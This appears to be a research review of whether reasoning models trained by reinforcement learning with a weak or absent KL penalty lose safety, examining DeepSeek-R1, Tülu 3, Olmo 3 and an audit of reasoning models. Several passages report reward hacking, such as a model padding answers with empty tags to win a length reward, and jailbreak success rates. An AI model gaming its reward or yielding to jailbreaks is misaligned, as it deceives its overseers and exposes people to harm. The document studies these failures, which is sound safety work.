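# Safety loss in reasoning models trained with a weak KL penalty or none: the evidence

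## The KL penalty, and how its effect on safety can be measured

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before giving a final answer. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. Many recipes for this stage include a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, while others set the penalty very low or leave it out. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

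Reasoning training can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gathers evaluations with mixed results. Some models refused less after training on reasoning, while the reasoning model ranked as safer on other test sets. Where safety fell, a weak or missing KL penalty is an obvious possible cause, because the penalty is meant to keep a model from changing too much.

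### How a model learns to refuse, and what RLVR adds

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example conversations. According to the survey, they usually teach it to refuse in the same way, by fine-tuning it on sensitive prompts paired with refusals. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose between two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and RL makes the answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

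Safety training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, and its effect may be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that current safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens (word pieces) of an answer. Changing those tokens can therefore make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

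Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. The most widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The reward doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests, because the training set normally contains none. It favours answering over declining, since declining a maths problem gets no reward.

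### The objective

With a KL penalty, RLVR maximises

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer the model samples for it. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the checker confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes y after x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken at the start of the RL stage. E is an average over training prompts and, in the reward term, over sampled answers too. The KL term is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that are improbable under the reference model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

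The coefficient β sets the weight of divergence relative to reward. At β = 0.05, one nat of divergence subtracts a twentieth of the reward for a correct answer; at β = 0 there is no penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses the objective in this form, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same expression for RLHF, with a learned reward and often the SFT model as reference.

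The same value of β can restrain training by different amounts in different setups. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that RLHF normally subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which presents GRPO, says this keeps the calculation of relative scores simple. GRPO also divides those scores by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. When rewards are 0 or 1, this standard deviation is at most about one half, so dividing by it at least roughly doubles the gap between a right and a wrong answer without changing the KL term. The KL estimate can also be inaccurate. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects a common estimator whose gradient was biased because the samples came from a slightly older copy of the model.

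### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

In RLHF, the reward model learns from answers that the initial model wrote, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike those. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the KL penalty as the common way to keep the model where the reward is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, argue that the penalty can be removed when a rule-based checker provides the reward, because the checker stays accurate however far the model moves from its starting point.

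*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls the KL penalty unnecessary because reasoning models move far from the starting model during training anyway. *Magistral* (2025), on the first reasoning models of the French company Mistral, makes the same argument and adds that the penalty requires keeping a reference copy of the model in memory. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without KL terms and got the best stability and benchmark scores without them.

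| Recipe | Began from | Training problems | Reason for β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Base model | Mathematics | The model moves far from its start anyway |
| Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues | Base model | Mathematics | A rule-based checker stays accurate; saves memory and compute; may perform better |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | Base model | Mathematics and reasoning | KL terms slowed training, used compute and needed tuning |
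| *Magistral* (Medium) | Mistral Medium 3 | Mathematics and code | The model moves far anyway; the reference copy costs too much |

None of these arguments is about refusal. Liu and colleagues' argument is about the accuracy of the reward, so it leaves open whether the penalty also preserves behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. The three recipes that began from base models had little refusal training to preserve, but Magistral Medium began from a model that could already follow instructions and call functions. If models drift far from their starting point even with a weak penalty, as has been observed, then removing the penalty is harmless to training, but it was probably not protecting much either.

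Not every group found that it could do without the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can help in some domains, including mathematics. *APO* (2025) found that models that take images as well as text improved faster on reasoning tasks without the penalty but scored lower on general benchmarks. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

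### What the penalty can protect

The KL term is averaged over the training prompts, which in these recipes are mathematics, code and other checkable problems. Training never compares the trained model with the reference model on harmful requests, such as a request for malware. The penalty can therefore affect refusals only through the weights that produce both refusals and answers to the training problems. Limiting how far those weights move on the training problems partly limits how much refusals can change.

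How much a penalty computed on reasoning prompts also limits drift on harmful ones is an empirical question. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies a different penalty, which limits how far fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations along a direction linked to safety. The penalty is computed on reasoning examples alone, but the paper argues that the limit carries over to all inputs because fine-tuning adds the same change to the weights whatever the prompt. The weight change is indeed the same for every prompt, but it can alter the output greatly on one and hardly at all on another. In *SAVeR²* (2026), safety training made the model diverge sharply from its earlier version on safety prompts, throughout the answer, and very little on general ones. The training was designed to produce this pattern, so the result isn't evidence of what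 RLVR does by accident, but it shows that a model can drift little on ordinary prompts while drifting a lot on harmful ones.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality: if the average KL divergence on a set of prompts is at most κ, the average of any judge's label between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(κ/2) on that set. A drift of 0.02 nats on harmful prompts would limit the change in the share of harmful answers to 10 percentage points. But the guarantee holds only for the prompts and context in which the divergence was measured. In that paper, training ran with a guardrail in the context, and a bound obtained there did not extend to plain chat. Similarly, a bound obtained on algebra problems does not extend to harmful requests.

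At small β the penalty is also cheap to override, even on a prompt that it does cover. Suppose that the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time and the trained model 50%. Sort all possible answers into refusals and everything else. Sorting into groups can only lower a KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least

0.50 · ln(0.50 / 0.95) + 0.50 · ln(0.50 / 0.05) ≈ −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83 nats

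The KL divergence is exactly this minimum if the model keeps the wording of its refusals and compliant answers and changes only how often each occurs. The resulting penalty is 0.0008 of reward at β = 0.001 and 0.04 at β = 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. These figures assume that the harmful request is in the training set. If it is not, the lost refusals themselves add nothing to the penalty, which then reflects only how the same weight change affects the maths answers.

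Even a β of 0.001 can affect training. *Euston* (2026), a training report on a mathematical model, calls that value low and says it leaves the model "substantial freedom" to move. Yet in *Kevin* (2025), on a model that writes programs for graphics processors, the same value made the reward level off, while the run at β = 0 kept improving. Length may explain the difference, since KL adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.1 nats per token over a 5,000-token answer totals 500 nats, which at β = 0.001 subtracts half the reward for a correct answer. A small β can thus penalize changes to long chains of reasoning heavily while barely penalizing changes to a refusal that a few opening tokens decide.

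### Four outcomes, and where judges err

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, and the meaning of a fall in this rate depends on the type of prompt. A fall is a loss of safety on harmful prompts but an improvement on harmless ones. On unanswerable prompts, it means the model has started to make things up. The simplest scorer looks for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", so it misses refusals that are worded differently and wrongly counts answers that apologise and then comply. Researchers therefore often use a language model as a judge, either a general one with written criteria or one fine-tuned for the task, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

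A reasoning model's safety score also depends on which text the judge evaluates. The survey cites tests of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model (distillation is SFT on a stronger model's outputs) in which the reasoning was safe less often than the final answer. A judge that evaluates both will rate the model less safe than one that evaluates only the answer.

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that obtain a harmful answer. It depends on the attacks and on how many tries each request gets. It also cannot show further safety loss once it reaches 100%, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on the HarmBench test set in one evaluation in the survey.

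For plainly worded harmful requests, the corresponding measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of requests that receive a harmful answer. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because some answers are evasive, muddled or useless. If a judge grades how detailed and practical an answer is, the score therefore reflects both the model's willingness to comply and its ability to do so. The survey reports that reasoning models tend to give more detailed answers to harmful prompts, so their harm scores could rise after RL even if they refuse just as often.

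Results also depend on the test set. On AirBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored as safer than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same company. On the Chinese set CNSafe, R1 was less safe than V3, with an attack success rate that was 21.7 points higher on average.

Reward hacking means obtaining the reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of solving the task. A successful hack raises the training reward, so researchers need a second, better measure to detect it. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as judge and compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a stronger judge as the standard, which works only to the extent that the stronger judge does not make the same mistakes as the weaker one. Other researchers read samples of the model's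 output. In the visual-spatial study, they found answers with an empty reasoning section, and when they added a reward for length, some answers contained extra empty tags instead of more reasoning.

### Three designs

The weakest way to judge the penalty is to measure one model before and after a single training run. If the first measurement uses the exact checkpoint from which RL began, the difference is the effect of the whole run. But because the run used only one β, we can't tell how much of the change another value would have prevented.

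Comparing recipes brings in models trained with different KL penalties, but the recipes also differ in many other ways. *DAPO* raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 30% under plain GRPO to 50%. Its table of gains lists five changes, added one after another, and removing the KL term is not among them. A researcher who found that the plain GRPO model and the final DAPO model refuse at different rates could not attribute the difference to the penalty.

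An ablation of β changes only the KL penalty, keeping the starting model, data, reward and number of steps the same. Chen and colleagues compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 and tested for forgetting on tasks that included two safety test sets.

Even in this design, the penalised model may look safer after equal numbers of steps only because it has learned less, since the penalty can slow learning, as it did in *Kevin*. A fair comparison also matches the two runs on reward. If the run without a penalty collapses, its safety score is that of a broken model. With β = 0, the model's movement is still constrained, because GRPO clips the size of each update and training on the model's own samples tends to keep it near its starting point. Measuring drift on harmful prompts as well as on training prompts would show whether the penalty affected the model's responses to harmful prompts at all, and running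 several random seeds would show whether the difference in safety exceeds the noise between runs.

### Confounders

Outside a clean ablation, six other differences between models can pass for an effect of the penalty.

- The starting model. A base model has had little refusal training, so RL has little to erode. Comparing its RL-trained descendant with the same maker's chat model charges RL with the absence of a stage that never took place.
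- Supervised traces. Many reasoning models imitate written reasoning before RL or instead of it, and the survey cites a clear decline in safety after distillation on a Chinese test set. Ordinary SFT has no KL penalty to weaken. Closely related models can differ here: Magistral Medium had RL alone, whereas Magistral Small first learned from Medium's outputs.
- Training data. Safety prompts or general conversation in the RL mixture change what the reward favours, and they also change where the KL term applies.
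- Reasoning at test time. On two test sets in the survey, making a model skip or shorten its reasoning gave safer answers from the same weights.
- The prompt template, the fixed text around a question. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with no template, and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek-R1. These are accuracy figures, but a format that can abolish correct answers can plausibly move refusals too.
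- Length of training. More steps give the model more opportunity to drift at any β, and published recipes run for very different numbers of steps.

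## DeepSeek-R1, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: safety scores before and after reinforcement learning

Discussions of unsafe reasoning models often cite DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained with a weak KL penalty. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a stronger penalty for its Tülu 3 models and published a safety score after every stage of training. Ai2 reportedly dropped the penalty for its later Olmo 3 models.

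### DeepSeek-R1's penalty and its moving reference

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero had RL alone, with a reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. R1 went through four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of reasoning traces, rewritten to be readable. This produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
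2. RL on reasoning problems, which produced Dev2.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, which produced Dev3. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, most of them sampled from the model that came out of stage 2.
4. RL on reasoning problems, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness added near the end. This produced R1.

DeepSeek set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and for stage 2 of R1, and stage 4 kept most of the settings of stage 2. R1 was therefore trained with a penalty, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, which weakened the penalty further. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

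With a fixed reference, the KL penalty depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point throughout training. When the current model replaces the reference, the KL divergence drops to zero. The penalty then covers only movement since the replacement, so it no longer pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

The earlier example of a refusal rate that falls from 95% to 50% shows how large the difference can be. Against a fixed reference, the fall corresponds to at least 0.83 nats. Now suppose that it happens over nine periods, with a drop of 5 percentage points in each and a new reference after each. The first period has the largest divergence:

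0.90 · ln(0.90 / 0.95) + 0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0.05) ≈ 0.021 nats

The final model is the same, but the penalty never exceeds about a fortieth of what it would have been at the end with the fixed reference. This again assumes that the harmful request is among the training prompts.

The same effect follows from the training objective. For a fixed reference π₀, the model that maximises J is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

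If π* becomes the new reference and training again reaches the optimum, the exponent becomes 2r/β. After k such periods it is kr/β, the same as with a single fixed reference and a penalty of β/k. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400, so a β of 0.001 would be equivalent to about 0.00004 with a fixed reference. Real training does not reach the optimum within 400 steps, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

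DeepSeek also loosened GRPO's clipping, which is another limit on drift. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. In stage 2, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold in one update before clipping took effect. The lower limit was −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach. Guo and colleagues report that smaller values of ε cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance.

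R1's safety is also harder to trace back to its penalty because both SFT stages started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Stage 2 therefore affected R1 only through the reasoning traces used in stage 3. Even if the model lost refusals in stage 2, a stronger penalty there could have helped R1 only by changing those traces. The RL that acted directly on R1's weights was the 1,700 steps of stage 4.

### R1 compared with V3

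DeepSeek's safety report compares R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The results below were measured without the company's risk control system, a filter that sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review and can withdraw an answer. People who download the model weights run R1 without that filter.

| Test | Measure | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public test sets | Average safety score, higher is safer | 91.5% | 85.9% |
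| HarmBench, one of the six | Safety score, higher is safer | 67.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,120 in-house questions | Unsafe answers, lower is safer | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| In-house questions in 50 languages | Safety score, higher is safer | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe answers, lower is safer | 36.4% | 85.9% |

DeepSeek took the scores for four of the six public test sets from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford University. R1 and V3 are close on these four. R1 scored between 0.1 and 1.8 points lower on three of them and 2.2 points higher on Simple Safety Tests, which covers requests about subjects such as scams, child abuse and suicide. DeepSeek ran the other two test sets itself, and one of them, HarmBench, accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two models' averages.

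R1's HarmBench score depends heavily on whether the judge sees its reasoning. DeepSeek used GPT-4o as the judge because it found the smaller model in the official method unreliable. R1 scored 35.0% with its reasoning included and 58.0% with the reasoning hidden, compared with 67.0% for V3. Hiding the reasoning therefore removes 23 of the 32 points between the models. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's poor score mainly to copyright, because the model writes out song lyrics on request and HarmBench counts that as harmful. A lower score for this reason is weak evidence about whether the model would help with a weapon.

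The in-house questions cover 28 kinds of harm, with 20 questions for each in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o classified the answers as safe, unsafe or rejected, and its labels matched human ones in more than 95% of a sample. The gap between R1 and V3 is harder to attribute to copyright on these questions. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions on illegal and criminal behaviour, the highest rate of the six models tested, compared with 17.3% for V3. On harmful behaviour, which includes physical harm, psychological harm and privacy violations but also intellectual property, the figures were 32.5% and 17.5%. The two models had the same rate on discrimination. The accompanying text describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on illegal behaviour, which is true only of the filtered service, where the rate was 6.6%.

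R1 also rejected slightly fewer of these questions than V3 (5.6% against 8.1%), but that drop of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 7.6-point rise in unsafe answers. Most of the additional unsafe answers must therefore have replaced answers that engaged with the question and warned of the risk, which DeepSeek counts as the best outcome. A study that recorded only refusals would have missed most of the decline in safety.

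The largest difference appeared under jailbreaks. DeepSeek joined its questions at random to 2,232 jailbreak templates and again used GPT-4o to judge the answers. V3's rate of unsafe answers about doubled, from 17.6% to 36.4%, while R1's more than tripled, from 25.2% to 85.9%. Guo and colleagues call R1's built-in safety moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o. This is roughly true for plain questions, where GPT-4o's rate was 22.0%, but under jailbreaks GPT-4o's rate rose only to 30.4%. The GPT-4o figures reflect any filters OpenAI applies as well as the model itself. DeepSeek gives no in-house results with the reasoning hidden, so some of the R1 answers counted as unsafe may have been unsafe only in the reasoning.

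The outside tests in the survey discussed earlier also gave conflicting results on which of the two models is safer. Overall, there is evidence of a weakness against jailbreaks and a smaller, less consistent one on plain requests.

Comparing R1's safety scores with V3's cannot show how much of R1's weakness comes from the weak KL penalty, because V3 was not a stage in R1's training. The two share a base model, but V3 had its own SFT and RL, and R1 reused only part of V3's SFT data. R1 was also trained on about 600,000 reasoning examples and reasons before it answers, and either could affect its safety even without RL.

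Measuring how RL affected safety would require comparing Dev1 with Dev2 and Dev3 with R1. DeepSeek published capability scores for all four checkpoints, but safety scores only for the finished R1. The capability scores offer a little indirect evidence. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score was 71.7 before stage 2 and 72.0 after it. RL on reasoning problems at β = 0.001 therefore barely changed instruction following, which the reward did not cover. On two tests of general chat quality, one score rose by 5.7 points and the other fell by 3.8. The IFEval result is only a hint about safety, because refusals may be more fragile than instruction following.

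R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IFEval, while its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, scored 58.6. The gap is weak evidence that RL reduced instruction following, because the two models may have needed different prompts and neither had been trained to follow instructions. R1-Zero is even weaker evidence on whether RL removes refusals, because its base model had not been trained to refuse.

### What the harmlessness training did

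DeepSeek added general prompts and learned rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps. One reward model scored helpfulness, and another, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored safety. The safety model scored the entire response, including the reasoning, so the model being trained could not get a high safety score by reasoning harmfully and then giving a safe answer.

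The general data contained 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness. If the batch size stayed at 32 questions per step, the model saw at most 12,800 questions in the last 400 steps, and some of these were reasoning problems. It would therefore have seen only a small part of the general data.

DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training on the learned rewards led to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The KL penalty is meant to limit this problem in RLHF, but a β of 0.001 did not prevent it. It is unknown whether a larger β would have, because DeepSeek responded by stopping training earlier instead.

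With harmlessness questions in the training set, the KL penalty now also applied directly to potentially harmful requests. But if the reference was still being replaced every 400 steps, it was at first the model from step 1,200, and from step 1,600 onwards a model that had already begun the safety training. The penalty would then have kept the model close to whatever refusal behaviour remained after the earlier steps, limiting movement towards safer answers as much as towards harmful ones. A stronger penalty at this point could even have made R1 less safe.

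Without a safety score for Dev3, we can't tell how much safer these 400 steps made the model. Stage 4 as a whole greatly improved general chat, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, from 62.1 to 87.6. But the finished model was still less safe than V3 on most of DeepSeek's own tests. R1's scores therefore reflect the combined effect of training with a weak penalty and a later attempt to repair safety in a short final phase.

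### Tülu 3: a safety score after every stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for each training stage, which are missing for R1. The paper introduced the name RLVR and describes a family of chat models that Ai2 trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models using SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. The Tülu 3 models can work through a maths problem step by step, but they don't produce the very long reasoning of R1.

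The training data for the models with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters were as follows.

| Stage | Training prompts | Prompts on safety and when to decline | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 | 110,983 | No penalty |
| DPO | Up to 425,145 | Up to 63,695 | 5 |
| RLVR | 29,946, half mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints | None | 0.05 at 8B; 0.07 or 0.7 at 70B |

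DPO also has a β that controls how strongly training ties the model to a reference, but its value cannot be compared with the β in RLVR because the formulas differ. For RLVR at 70B, Lambert and colleagues give β as 0.07 in their table of settings and 0.7 in the text.

Their safety score is an average over six test sets. A classifier called WildGuard detects whether the model refused. The model earns points for refusing harmful prompts and, on two of the sets, also for answering harmless prompts that look harmful. RLVR began from the DPO checkpoint, so the last column shows the change over the RL stage alone.

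| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Change in DPO | Change in RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −5.4 | −0.7 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

RLVR lowered the safety score slightly at two sizes and raised it at the third. If we treat the test prompts as independent samples, the standard error of such a change is roughly one point. Only the drop at 8B comes close to statistical significance. Ai2 published one final model per size, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

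Most of the fall at 8B came from one test set. On Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in jailbreak templates, the score dropped from 69.7 to 62.0 during RLVR. The set has 300 prompts, so the model failed to refuse about 23 more of them. Scores on the other five sets changed by between −2.3 and +0.9 points, and on plain harmful requests from HarmBench the score rose by 0.3. At 70B, the Do-Anything-Now score fell by only 1.3 points. The 70B model's largest fall, 2.5 points, was on XSTest, which has more harmless prompts than harmful ones. That fall could mean the model refused more harmless requests, answered more harmful ones, or both.

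DPO reduced safety much more than RL did. It lowered the Do-Anything-Now score by 18.6 points for the 8B model and 24.7 for the 70B model, even though the DPO data included safety prompts and the method ties the model to a reference model. The 8B model's overall safety score fell 7.6 points between the SFT version and the finished model. More than three quarters of that loss happened before RL began, so comparing only those two versions could lead someone to blame RL for it.

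These scores show that RLVR with a KL penalty, on data without any safety prompts, can leave refusals almost intact. The penalty may not be the reason, since Ai2's settings limited drift in several other ways.

| Setting | R1-Zero | Tülu 3 8B, RLVR stage |
|---|---|---|
| RL began from | Base model | Model after SFT and DPO |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO, an older RL algorithm |
| β | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 1, plus a format reward | 10 |
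| Reference model | Replaced every 400 steps | The initial model |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Answers sampled in training | About 5.3 million | 100,000 planned |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | 2,048 tokens |

Tülu's β was fifty times DeepSeek's, but relative to the reward its penalty was only about five times as strong. Ai2 gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so its β of 0.05 had the same weight as 0.005 would with a reward of 1. GRPO's rescaling of rewards and DeepSeek's moving reference widen the gap again. PPO also applies the penalty to the reward at every token, which Guo and colleagues say may discourage long answers.

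The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher for R1-Zero. In Ai2's final 70B run, the KL divergence stayed well below 1, and Lambert and colleagues think the low learning rate was probably responsible. When they tried a higher rate in early 70B experiments, the divergence could rise sharply at the start and the model's average score fell noticeably. At every size, Ai2 also released a checkpoint from before the end of the run, which left less time for drift. It chose the 8B checkpoint for its results on mathematics and instruction following.

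Ai2 varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, in its development experiments, training on school mathematics from the same DPO checkpoint with six values from 0.1 down to 0.001. At lower values the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across the evaluations was usually lower. The exception was a set of runs that added scores from a reward model to the checker's reward, where the largest divergence came with the highest average. These experiments are better evidence on the penalty than any comparison between finished models, because other settings stayed the same. They support the idea that a stronger penalty preserves general ability. But the published plots show only mathematics scores and the overall average, so a fall in the average could have come entirely from skills other than safety.

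The same experiments show that β alone is a poor measure of drift, because models trained with the same β can drift by different amounts. Ai2 ran RLVR from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints at the same values of β. Both models reached similar rewards, but the one that started from SFT drifted further because it was worse at mathematics to begin with.

### Olmo 3 and comparisons between families

Olmo 3 looks like a natural counterpart to Tülu 3, since it comes from the same institute and reportedly had no KL penalty in RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in several versions. The Think models, which reason before answering, are the relevant ones here. The Instruct models give shorter and more direct answers. RL-Zero 7B went directly from the base model to RL, so it has the same limitation as R1-Zero as a test of lost refusals.

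If an Olmo 3 Think model lost more safety during RL than Tülu 3 did, the missing KL penalty would be only one of many possible explanations. Ai2 built Olmo 3 on its own base models and Tülu 3 on Meta's, so the two families already differed before RL. The Think models also write long reasoning, which gives a judge more text to object to. The RL data, length of training and safety tests may also differ. In addition, the safety score of a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests before RL can fall further than that of a model that already complies often.

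The Tülu 3 results suggest how large these other influences can be. All three models came from the same family of base models and went through the same three stages, yet the effect of RLVR ranged from −1.7 to +1.2 points. A gap of two or three points between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 would be no larger than the spread within Tülu 3. β would be only one possible explanation for a much larger gap.

Olmo 3 is nevertheless well suited to a better experiment, because Ai2 gives access to its intermediate stages. An outside group could test a Think model immediately before and after RL, with the same prompts and judge, to measure how the whole RL stage affected safety. To isolate the effect of the KL penalty, the group would also have to vary its coefficient, β, in training runs from the same checkpoint. The UK AI Security Institute has varied the penalty in training runs on Olmo 3, but it was studying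 reward hacking, not refusals.

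## An audit of reasoning models against instruction-tuned models

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, which are ordinary assistants without reasoning training. The reasoning models had been trained by SFT on reasoning traces, GRPO or distillation, and models trained by each method behaved worse than the instruction-tuned models on several tests. The researchers suggest that RL can shift a model's behaviour when the reward doesn't account for trustworthiness or when a KL penalty enforces it only weakly. Anyone who blames a weak penalty for unsafe reasoning models is therefore likely to cite this audit.

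### Six kinds of test

The audit's main list has 15 publicly released models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: five instruction-tuned, three made by SFT, three by GRPO and four by distillation. Kini and colleagues paired each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned baseline and tested six kinds of behaviour.

- Safety: the model receives harmful requests from a set called HADES, which it should refuse.
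- Toxicity: the model continues about 1,200 offensive texts. The system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) is neutral, encourages toxic language or forbids it. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scores the result.
- Stereotyping: the model agrees or disagrees with prejudiced statements, and a language model judges the answers. Some system prompts are jailbreaks, either "targeted" at a named group or "untargeted".
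- Machine ethics: the model labels an action "wrong" or "not wrong".
- Robustness: the model answers news questions from 2023 and from late 2025, after its training data ended.
- Privacy: the prompt contains personal details of five people and asks the model for one of them.

The researchers scored only final answers, so toxic or harmful text in the reasoning did not count against a model, unlike in DeepSeek's main HarmBench test of R1.

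The table gives the averages for each training method in per cent. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | SFT | GRPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 |
| Toxicity score, prompt forbidding toxicity | 13.46 | 40.89 | 20.89 | 13.77 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 4.91 | 4.46 | 14.40 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers, untargeted jailbreak | 1.82 | 6.85 | 11.15 | 8.75 |
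| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 |

The GRPO models gave about six times as many stereotyped answers as the instruction-tuned ones under untargeted jailbreaks, and refused thirty times as many harmless ethics questions. The extra refusals make a model less useful rather than less safe, and some may be answers without a clear verdict that the scorer counted as refusals. The smallest SFT model, s1.1-1.5B, refused 100% of the short ethics questions with no examples in the prompt and 0% with five, and real refusals would be unlikely to disappear so completely.

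### The fall in safety from 80% to 20%

The audit's most striking result is on HADES, where the safety score, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, falls from 80% for instruction-tuned models to 20% for distilled ones. Kini and colleagues report no HADES score for any GRPO model, so this result can't show what RL does to refusals, with or without a KL penalty.

The appendix has model-by-model tables for the other five kinds of behaviour but none for safety. We therefore can't tell whether all four distilled models scored near 20% or a few very low scores pulled the average down.

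The summary chart that contains this result mixes training methods. Five of its six bars, covering toxicity, ethics, robustness and privacy, show SFT models. Only the stereotyping bar shows GRPO models, so the other five do not show the effects of RL.

Even for distillation, no model in the audit fell from 80% to 20%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the four distilled models in the audit were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are all base models. The instruction-tuned baselines were sister models that had received refusal training, which the distilled models never had. Much of the gap could come from that missing training.

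DeepSeek made one of its distilled models from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Comparing those two would be a much better test of whether distillation removes refusals, but Kini and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models of that size.

### Which models produce the GRPO averages

Each GRPO average covers only three models, and the scores behind it vary widely.

| Measure | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Third model | Average |
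|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 23.59 | 35.66 | 34.87 (Qwen3-4B) | 31.37 |
| Stereotyped answers, untargeted jailbreak | 22.83 | 5.00 | 5.63 (DeepCoder-14B) | 11.15 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 46.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 (Qwen3-4B) | 15.77 |

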